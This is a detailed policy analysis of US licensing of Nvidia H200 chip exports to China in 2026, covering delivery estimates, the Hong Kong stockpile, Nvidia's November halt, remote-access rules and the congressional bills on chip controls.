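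After the summit, Trivium China argued that Beijing was trying to gain time for Chinese chipmakers to catch up, and could tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington did not suddenly and sharply tighten them. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also described less urgency in Beijing to get the controls eased. CSIS found the muted discussion surprising and attributed more of it to the format, since symbolic leaders' meetings are poorly suited to settling technical disputes.

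Trivium's explanation fits Beijing's treatment of the H200 well, but it works less well for chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. Looser controls on that equipment would help China make its own chips sooner, so Beijing has good reason to want those controls eased. If Beijing really did not ask about any chip-related controls, a lack of interest in Nvidia's products cannot be the whole reason.

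Beijing may have expected a refusal. Greer had said publicly a month earlier that the controls were not up for negotiation, and asking would have invited an American demand in return. Beijing could also get the lesser of the two aims that Brookings described without asking for it. The Asia Group thought it unclear whether Washington had in effect committed to holding off on new export controls, but the friendly summit and Xi's planned autumn visit to Washington made new ones more awkward to impose.

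All these readings depend heavily on Greer's account. Greer, an American official, had an interest in showing that the controls had stayed out of the talks, as he had said they would. The Chinese commerce ministry neither confirmed nor contradicted him in its statements of 16 and 20 May.

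## How many H200s reached China after the summit

About 40,000 H200s had probably entered mainland China by early November 2026, and Nvidia had sold Chinese customers roughly twice that number. A further stock in Hong Kong, reportedly about 600,000 chips, needed Beijing's permission to cross the border. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping. Neither government publishes a count, so the mainland total is an estimate based on anonymous reports.

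### The first deliveries

Nvidia had delivered no H200s when Trump left Beijing in May. Official word of the first shipments came on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

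Kessler had a reason to make the number sound small, because the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, was attacking the licences at the same hearing. But the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so members could check what he said. He does not seem to have held the chips back himself. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

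Deliveries picked up over the next month. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to Tom's Hardware. The newspaper said the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 in earlier reports. Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips to stay off the mainland and directed the buyers to Hong Kong.

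By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, the same amount per company as in August, one person told Reuters. Beijing may have been admitting one batch of equal size for each company and adding companies over time, though two anonymous reports are weak evidence for that.

Reuters did not name the companies. If they were the four it asked for comment (Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent), the total would be 40,000 chips. Three companies would make it 30,000, and five 50,000. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Reuters' sources did not say how many.

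Forty thousand H200s is about 2% of the number Chinese firms had ordered in December 2025, and a fifth of the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly treating as an upper limit in July. That many H200s have about the same raw processing power as 17,600 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips.

### The stock in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The city is part of China but has its own customs territory, so chips can enter without the import approval that the mainland requires. However, BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since 2020, so an H200 sent there counts against a US licence even if it never reaches a mainland data centre.

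Chinese companies could in principle run the chips in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware points out that the city does not have enough power for them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Most of the chips are presumably still in their packaging.

Kessler called the quantity of chips trivial in mid-July, even with Hong Kong included. If Nvidia exported the stock under licence, nearly all of it must therefore have arrived in the following 16 weeks, at a rate of roughly 37,000 chips a week. Every batch would have had to pass through the United States for laboratory testing and the 25% duty.

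The duty makes the reported number harder to believe. The Standard reported a price of around $27,000 per chip for the December 2025 orders. At that price, the stock would be worth $16.2 billion and the duty could reach about $4 billion. Nvidia or its partners would have paid this nonrefundable duty on goods that Beijing had not agreed to admit, which would be a strange risk. They may have expected approval after the first deliveries in the summer, or the number may be too high or include chips stored elsewhere.

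Nvidia had enough H200s to build up such a stock. It had 700,000 on hand in December 2025 and restarted production in March. In August the Financial Times put Nvidia's holdings at around 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers. Reuters' sources probably counted many of the same chips in November.

The stock and the mainland deliveries add up to about 640,000 chips. That is within the US quotas, which would let ten buyers take up to 750,000 in total. But under the 50% cap, Nvidia could export 640,000 only if it had shipped about 1.28 million H200s for use in the United States.

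### What $2.4 billion of sales implies

Nvidia provided the only official sales figure. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer and by then its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ended 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The quarter began on 27 July and covers most of the delivery period.

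At $27,000 per chip, the reported numbers fit together like this:

- Chips sold: $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000
- Chips delivered to the mainland: 4 companies × 10,000 = 40,000
- Chips sold but not among those deliveries: 89,000 − 40,000 = 49,000
- Chips in Hong Kong that nobody has bought, if the 49,000 are there too: 600,000 − 49,000 = 551,000

The price is the weakest input. It dates from orders placed before Washington had settled the duty, and Nvidia and its customers may since have agreed on something else. A higher or lower price changes the gap considerably:

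| Price per chip | Chips sold for $2.4 billion | Left after 40,000 mainland deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | 49,000 |
| $35,000 | 69,000 | 29,000 |

The $2.4 billion is too little to cover the Hong Kong stock as well, because Nvidia would have had to sell the chips at an unrealistically low $4,000 each. Nvidia is also unlikely to have recorded the sales earlier, because the previous quarter ended only 12 days after Kessler's testimony.

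Nvidia therefore probably still owned most of the stock. Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when the buyer gains control of the goods. Moving chips to a Hong Kong warehouse is not a sale, even if the company built them with a particular customer in mind. At $27,000 each, the 551,000 unsold chips would be worth about $14.9 billion.

That leaves the smaller gap of about 49,000 chips. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies bought them and kept them in Hong Kong, as their regulators had told them to. Nvidia reports revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, so a chip that Tencent stores in Hong Kong still counts as a sale to China. Some may also have been with distributors, since Nvidia could record a sale to a distributor such as Lenovo before the chip reached the company that will use it.

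The gap may be smaller than it appears. Nvidia sells Hopper chips on boards of eight and often supplies networking equipment with them. If the $2.4 billion includes the boards and networking equipment, it represents fewer chips. It could also include some H20s, although Beijing had been discouraging firms from buying those. Reuters' sources also may not have known of every delivery.

The Chinese sales made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the October quarter, which was $107.6 billion. In August Nvidia had forecast total revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the Chinese sales account for less than a third of the difference. Data-centre revenue grew by $18.6 billion from the $89 billion that Nvidia (2026) had reported for the July quarter. That increase was nearly eight times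 what the Chinese customers spent.

### The halt in November

Kress gave the sales figure and announced the end of the sales on the same call. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia also left China out of its forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast is weak evidence by itself, and much weaker than Kress's statement about shipments, because Nvidia had made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips. Some headlines treated the two announcements as one. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), for example, pairs the halt with the exclusion from the forecast.

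Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is the best-supported explanation. Hundreds of thousands of H200s were already in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more and pay duty on them, which would explain a halt in exports from the United States. It is unclear whether Nvidia would still release chips from Hong Kong if the NDRC approved a purchase, because Kress's wording could refer to US exports alone or to releases from Hong Kong as well.

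Politics in Washington may have contributed. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and Congress was investigating Nvidia's dealings with companies linked to China. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's board might well have preferred to stop a business worth 2% of data-centre revenue, whatever Beijing decided.

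东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the call, listed new US export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. The rule that took effect two days later covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It does not directly affect H200s that Nvidia sends to China under licence, so it is a poor explanation for the halt. BIS could also have withdrawn the licences or let them expire, but there has been no public sign of either.

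### Huang's return and the Senate hearing

The US allowed the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang. He resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including one about a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. The scandal therefore quickly led to an inquiry into where Nvidia's chips had gone.

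On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back and had begun looking for a successor. Six days later it reinstated him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Trump had called Huang twice while he was away and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported that Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak, which suggests that the Chinese sales were a small part of the board's problems.

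Huang's return showed that he still had the administration's support, but that support had never been enough to get the chips into China.

On 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the US government permits the sales. That description closely fits the H200. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his position "totally unacceptable". Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott did not distinguish between licensed and smuggled chips.

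Huang also told the senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He thought the diversion happened after Nvidia sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of diverting them. The same day, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

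Huang's proposed remedy was Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that helps verify a chip's identity and location. He conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. China is the obvious example, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 partly over proposals to track exported chips. If Washington made such tracking a condition of H200 licences, Beijing would have another reason to refuse the chips.

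There was no public sign by 5 December that shipments had resumed. After the hearing, a White House spokesman said that "America's most advanced chips" must go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies". That wording does not rule out H200 sales to China, because the H200 is two generations behind the Vera Rubin systems Nvidia had begun shipping. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could clarify whether the licences still stand. The committee asked him to appear on 17 December and authorised a subpoena in case he declines.

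### What Chinese firms used instead

Chinese AI companies had never been able to count on the H200, so they had found other ways to get computing power, and many used domestic chips. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) even said the first deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

Prices on the unofficial market suggest otherwise. An eight-chip H200 server sold there for more than six million yuan at the end of October, or roughly $880,000 ($110,000 per chip). That is about four times the price in the December 2025 orders, although the server also includes processors, memory and other parts. A year earlier, a similar server cost about a third as much, or around $37,000 per chip. Buyers would not pay the difference if Chinese chips could do the same work.

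The shortage is also largely due to regulation. Enough H200s to fill 75,000 such servers were reportedly in Hong Kong. If Beijing let them into the mainland, the unofficial price would almost certainly collapse.

Smugglers also offered servers with the barred Blackwell chips. The servers cost more than 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) each, AsiaOne reported. If such a server holds eight B200s, it has about 2.3 times the raw processing power of the H200 server for 3.3 times the price. The older H200 would then be the better value for many buyers.

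The RTX Pro 5500 graphics card was a legal alternative. Orders for more than three million of the cards were worth over $35 billion at list price, more than twice the value of the entire Hong Kong stock. That is about $11,700 per card, less than half the price of an H200.

Nvidia does not appear to expect that money soon. It assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter to January, and its sales outside the data-centre business totalled only $8.2 billion in the quarter to October. Beijing could also block the cards, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025.

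### Rented computing and the November rule

Chinese developers got access to better hardware than the H200 by renting chips in other countries. A company in Beijing could rent space in a Malaysian data centre with Blackwell chips, send its data there, train a model and download the weights. No chip entered China, so the company needed no import approval from the NDRC, and US controls on exports to China mostly did not apply. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

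Some Chinese companies may have obtained chips through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May BIS issued guidance about a possible loophole that would have let subsidiaries outside China get Blackwells. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained to Kessler in July that the guidance let the companies keep the chips. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, and promised "future regulatory action in the area of chips and AI".

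A new BIS rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The need for a licence therefore depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are. For example, a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence if it trained models for a Chinese laboratory, but not if it used the same equipment to serve local banks.

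The rule, like the H200 licences, has a weak point in that it depends on knowing who the users are. A Chinese laboratory could rent chips through a reseller or a new company in a third country. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed Huang on how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, Huang replied that the users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is "a real problem". A data-centre operator is closer to the users than Nvidia is, but it also earns money from them.

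If BIS can enforce the rule, it may hurt Chinese laboratories more than the halt in H200 shipments does. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Losing that access would also make the H200s in Hong Kong more valuable to Chinese developers and give Beijing a stronger reason to let them in.

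## The dispute over selling H200s to China

The argument in Washington is mainly about what would happen if Chinese companies received large numbers of H200s, which they had not by December 2026. The Trump administration and Nvidia expect sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Many members of Congress in both parties and researchers at several US think tanks expect the chips to strengthen China's AI companies and, through them, its military.

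### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, provided the rationale for the policy. According to Khawam (2026) in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, which leaves Washington some leverage, than to give China a reason to build its own. In his view, strict controls had backfired by costing American companies revenue and driving their customers to Huawei and Cambricon.

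Much of the expected leverage comes from software, since programs written for Nvidia's CUDA platform are difficult to move to Huawei's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was referring to this dependence when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted", and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the argument more politely when he defended the January rule.

Selling chips to China gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply. But that threat, which the H20 ban made credible, also gives Chinese companies a reason to reduce their dependence.

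The other benefit is money, because sales in China help pay for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead, and the Treasury collects its 25%. If ten buyers used their full US quotas at the reported price of $27,000 per chip, Nvidia would take in about $20 billion (750,000 × $27,000). Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, so at that rate the quotas would add less than 5% to a year's revenue. Nvidia's research does not depend on that sum. The revenue argument was stronger when China provided 13% of Nvidia's sales, and it would be stronger again if Washington let Nvidia sell each new generation of chips there.

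### The case against

Critics of the sales argue first that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the chip shortage "the central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. Khawam also cites Alibaba's top AI scientist, who in January put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, mainly because of the shortage. Wang and Delach cite a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times that training-heavy work still favours chips like the H100 and H200.

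Executives and scientists who want more chips have a motive to stress the shortage, but Moonshot reportedly made a more specific forecast, that losing its overseas chips would double the time between its major releases. The forecast does not measure what H200s would add, because the overseas chips are rented and many are probably better than the H200. It also implies that releases would continue, though more slowly. But Moonshot would be unlikely to expect such a delay if it could get enough computing power in China.

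The H200 would help because it is far more powerful than anything Nvidia could previously sell in China, with about six times the processing power of the H20. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says Huawei does not plan to match it until late 2027 at the earliest.

Opponents of the sales argue that China's armed forces will benefit from whatever Chinese companies buy. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia of fighting to sell chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company.

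Some opponents of the sales also have a commercial interest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, and Nvidia profits from selling to them. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are a reason to check the figures.

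### How much computing power the sales would add

The January rule lets Nvidia export half as many H200s to China as it has shipped for use in the United States. Nvidia does not publish that figure, so every estimate of the cap begins with an estimate of US sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, shows its working most fully:

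- H200s sold worldwide: about 2 million
- Share sold for use in the United States: 85%, or 1.7 million
- Cap for China: half of that, or 850,000
- AMD's MI325X: sales equal to 97,000 H200s × 85% × 50% = about 41,000
- Total: the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s

The 85% figure is the weakest number because Egan and Sanders took it from the US share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, and H200s may have been distributed differently. If American customers bought only 75% of the H200s, the cap would be 750,000 chips, which happens to equal ten buyers' full quotas.

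Egan and Sanders compared the 890,000 figure with two forecasts of what Chinese factories would make in 2026. They converted Huawei's chips into H200 equivalents by total processing performance (TPP). An Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H200, and they assumed that the newer 910D would equal an H100, which has the same processing power as an H200.

- SemiAnalysis, a research firm: 300,000 910Cs × 0.76 = about 227,000 H200s
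- Bloomberg: 600,000 910Cs × 0.76, plus 100,000 910Ds = about 555,000 H200s
- Average: about 390,000 H200s

Licensed sales could bring China 2.3 times as much computing power as its own factories, based on the average forecast of their output. The ratio is 1.6 with Bloomberg's forecast and 3.9 with SemiAnalysis's, so uncertainty about Chinese output matters much more than uncertainty about the cap.

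Other researchers reached similar totals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the cap at between 787,000 and a million chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* equated 900,000 chips with about two years of Chinese production. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

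| Estimate | H200 equivalents China could buy | Compared with Chinese production | Implied Chinese production per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 890,000 | 2.3 times one year | 390,000 |
| CFR | 1,000,000 | 2.5 times one year | 400,000 |
| IFP | up to 1,000,000 | about 4 times one year | 250,000 |
| IAPS | 900,000 | about 2 years | 450,000 |

The estimates share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also probably understate the chips' value to a Chinese laboratory, since TPP does not measure the H200's faster memory or more reliable software.

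The total could be larger than any of these because BIS did not limit the new policy to the H200 and the MI325X. Egan and Sanders calculate that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the administration licensed every chip that now qualifies. McGuire worries more about the precedent. He estimates that if BIS applied the same 50% formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them and increase the computing power it installs that year by over 1,000%.

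The same sales look much smaller when compared with American computing power. By TPP, 850,000 H200s equal about 374,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips, or roughly a tenth of the 3.6 million Blackwells that Nvidia's customers had on order in late 2025. Supporters who call the sales modest and opponents who call them enormous can therefore both be using correct arithmetic.

In December 2025, before the cap existed, the Institute for Progress estimated how unlimited sales would affect the American lead in computing power. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that to 1.3 to 4 times if American companies used 8-bit arithmetic, and to 2.1 to 6.7 times if they used Blackwell's 4-bit mode at scale. The low figures assume very high Chinese demand. A fixed cap would reduce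 the lead less, and Egan and Sanders concede that the lead would still widen if US computing power kept tripling every year.

Beijing has so far decided how much of this computing power China gets. Against the CNAS figure of 390,000 for Chinese production in 2026, the quantities at each stage compare as follows:

| Stage | H200s | Share of expected Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| US cap, by the CNAS estimate | 850,000 | 218% |
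| Full quotas for ten buyers | 750,000 | 192% |
| Limit that Beijing reportedly considered in July | 200,000 | 51% |
| Probable mainland deliveries by early November | 40,000 | 10% |

The extra 10% helps the few companies that received the chips, but it is far less than critics feared in January. The critics were estimating how much the US rule permits, and nothing since May has shown those estimates to be wrong. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, China would gain more than a year's worth of its own production almost at once.

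### Whether sales would slow Chinese chipmaking

Sacks's theory depends on H200s taking sales in China from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Institute for Progress replies that China cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand, so Chinese companies would buy H200s as well as everything Huawei can produce. The imports would then add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

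In the short term the evidence favours that reply. Epoch AI found that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, limits Huawei's production. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. While Huawei lacks the memory to fill more orders, gaining orders or losing a few would make little difference to it.

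Beijing can also guarantee its chipmakers customers by requiring state bodies to buy Chinese chips and keeping foreign ones out of critical infrastructure, whatever Washington allows. Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that the purpose of importing Nvidia chips "is to catch up better". Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, was meanwhile expanding. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's output of processors for Ascend chips would rise about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026.

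The case for selling is stronger in the longer term. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030. Huawei will then have more chips to sell, but developers who have spent years on CUDA will be harder to win over. Sales today could therefore weaken Huawei's position later, even though they take no orders from it now. Critics have fewer answers to this argument, though they can point out that Beijing could order companies to switch.

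Events since May support parts of both arguments. Beijing protected its chipmakers anyway, as the Institute for Progress had predicted, by letting in only a small number of H200s for training and reserving inference for Chinese processors. But officials would have had little reason to ration the H200 if they thought it posed no threat to domestic chips, which suggests that they take Sacks's theory fairly seriously. The assumption that Washington could put the theory into practice by issuing licences has proved wrong.

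McGuire, quoted by Khawam, instead called Beijing's refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because any American chips would give China badly needed capacity. That explanation looks less likely now than it did in March, since Beijing kept up the restrictions after the summit.

Only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland, too few to tell whether a plentiful supply would keep developers on CUDA or reduce investment in Huawei.

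### Whether sales take chips from American buyers

Nvidia must certify that its exports to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s would hurt US customers, but strong evidence that making new ones for China would.

American companies had largely stopped buying the H200. Sales of H100s and H200s peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia held 700,000 unsold H200s. But companies that rent out computing power easily found customers for the H200s they owned. The typical rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, even though prices usually fall as chips age.

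American buyers might also have wanted the stock at the price Nvidia offered in China, which was about $27,000 per chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on US online markets. But large cloud companies negotiate private discounts, so $27,000 could be more than some of them would pay. IFP therefore wants BIS to ask applicants for their actual American orders and prices.

Making new H200s takes many of the same scarce inputs as making better chips. Nvidia needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), time on TSMC's production lines, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into a finished chip. Suppliers of all three had sold most or all of their capacity for at least the first half of 2026. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply, and Micron expected to meet 50% to 66% of its main customers' demand for memory.

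The H200 and the B200 use the same type of memory stack, but an H200 needs six and a B200 needs eight.

- Memory for 100,000 H200s: 100,000 × 6 = 600,000 stacks
- B200s that Nvidia could make with it: 600,000 ÷ 8 = 75,000
- Processing power lost: 75,000 × 36,000 = 2.7 billion TPP
- Processing power in the H200s: 100,000 × 15,832 = 1.58 billion TPP

Each H200 made for China therefore delays B200 production equal to about 1.7 times the H200's processing power. This is an upper limit, because IFP assumes that the supply of memory cannot grow and that Nvidia would otherwise have put every memory stack into a B200.

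Nvidia's decisions support the view that H200s for China compete with newer chips for manufacturing capacity. By early March it had made about 250,000 new H200s for China. It then reportedly stopped and moved the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which were in strong demand in the US, before restarting H200 production later that month. By IFP's ratio, making the 250,000 H200s could have delayed as many as 187,500 B200s.

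The stock in Hong Kong makes this the clearest harm so far. If any of the 600,000 chips came from new production, American customers waited longer for better chips so that Nvidia could make H200s that were sitting unused months later. Many of them could be older stock, however, since Nvidia had 700,000 before it restarted production. The American certification also covers only US customers. Egan and Sanders point out that the rule does not protect buyers in allied countries, who compete for the same chips.

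### Whether anyone can enforce the conditions

House members warned in January that the policy would be especially risky without strict enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). McGuire doubts that strict enforcement is possible. He argues that officials would have to refuse most or all sales if they applied the conditions faithfully, and that applying them loosely would protect very little. BIS appears to have applied them loosely when it cleared Tencent, which is on the Defense Department's list.

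The main difficulty is separating Chinese companies from the Chinese military. Egan and Sanders cite a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined organisations that had won more than one AI contract from the People's Liberation Army. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also requires companies to assist national-security agencies. A cloud company that promised BIS to exclude military users might therefore have to break either its promise or the law.

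IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reports that scholars have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on models from DeepSeek, one of the companies that Beijing told to expect H200s. The tenders are good evidence that the military uses commercial AI, but they reveal less about the licence conditions. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military office can run them on its own hardware without using an H200. Blocking military customers from a data centre would not prevent that. The military objection is strongest as an argument for limiting the total number of chips, because better commercial models will reach the armed forces in any case.

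That is also true in the United States, where the Defense Department has contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Supporters of sales could fairly answer that only a ban would meet the objection. McGuire would agree, as he wants the United States to sell China no AI chips.

Past smuggling shows how hard it is to track chips after the first sale. In 2024, researchers found that Huawei, which is on the Entity List, had probably obtained nearly three million TSMC chips through a company called Sophgo. More recently, a federal indictment alleged that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert American AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

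In both cases, the seller dealt with an apparently acceptable company and did not know, or says it did not know, where the chips would end up. Neither case involves a licensed H200, but Nvidia would have the same problem if it sold H200s through distributors in China.

Legal sales might reduce smuggling by giving Chinese companies another source of chips. The Institute for Progress assumed in its forecasts that buyers would still smuggle Blackwells if they could get H200s, because the newer chips are better. Blackwell servers were on sale illegally in China in October, but H200s were so scarce by then that those sales are weak evidence of what buyers would do if H200s were easy to get.

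Location checks could help with physical diversion. On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). But a tracker shows where a chip is, and a military user can rent the chip over a network without moving it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also found the H200 conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

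Remote access also weakens the case for a ban on sales. For most of 2026, Chinese laboratories could rent Blackwells in Malaysia, so denying them H200s in China would have achieved less than the critics' estimates imply. A ban will matter more if BIS can enforce its November rule on rented computing.

No licensed H200 is publicly known to have reached a barred user, but this is very weak evidence that the license conditions work, because so few of the chips are in mainland China and no American inspections there are known. Beijing's own restrictions have probably prevented more misuse than BIS's have. For example, IAPS calculated that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, but Beijing's July terms would forbid it from using them for inference.

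### The bills in Congress

Congress had nearly restricted chip sales in 2025. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The act's sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on that lobbying.

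Supporters tried again in 2026 with three bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three by July, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks (2026) reposted. Supporters again planned to attach them to the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December.

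By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included all three, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. Opponents had urged Congress to keep chip controls out of the bill. One of them, the columnist Tiahrt (2026), warned in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* of harm to the AI chip industry. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the OVERWATCH bill an assault on presidential authority.

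The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for the H200, and its effect depends heavily on the version. Mast's committee approved the House bill in January by 42 votes to 2. Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate bill in April with the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four others. His *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) summarises the version he secured in the Senate's defence bill in July.

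| | House bill, January | Senate bill, April | Defence bill, as described in July and December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | Banned | Banned | Banned for at least 18 months |
| Existing H200 licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | Banks's summary lists no cancellation |
| New H200 licences | Frozen until the administration sends Congress an AI strategy, then 30 days' notice for each | The same, with detailed certifications | Certifications to Congress before approval |
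| Congress's power over a licence | Can pass a resolution to block it | No special blocking vote | A 30-day window to block it, according to Faisal |

None of these versions bans the H200 outright. The April text of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) bans chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, well above the H200's 15,832. It also bans most weaker data-centre chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not replace the H200 with a new chip designed to fall just under the limit.

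The April text would still make sales very difficult. BIS would have to certify that a licence would not harm America's advantage over China in total installed processing power. Any sale to China reduces that advantage slightly, so an official who read the requirement literally could not approve any licence. The requirement would also apply to the H200s in Hong Kong, because Nvidia would need a new licence to transfer them to a Chinese company.

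The defence bill looks milder. Banks presents it as writing Trump's existing policy into law, and the certifications it requires on American supply, barred users and remote access largely repeat the January rule. But the Commerce Department would have to make those certifications to Congress, whereas under the rule BIS can rely on Nvidia's assurances. A vote to block a sale would have little force, since Trump could veto it. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s, and none of about 300 attempts to use it has stopped a sale.

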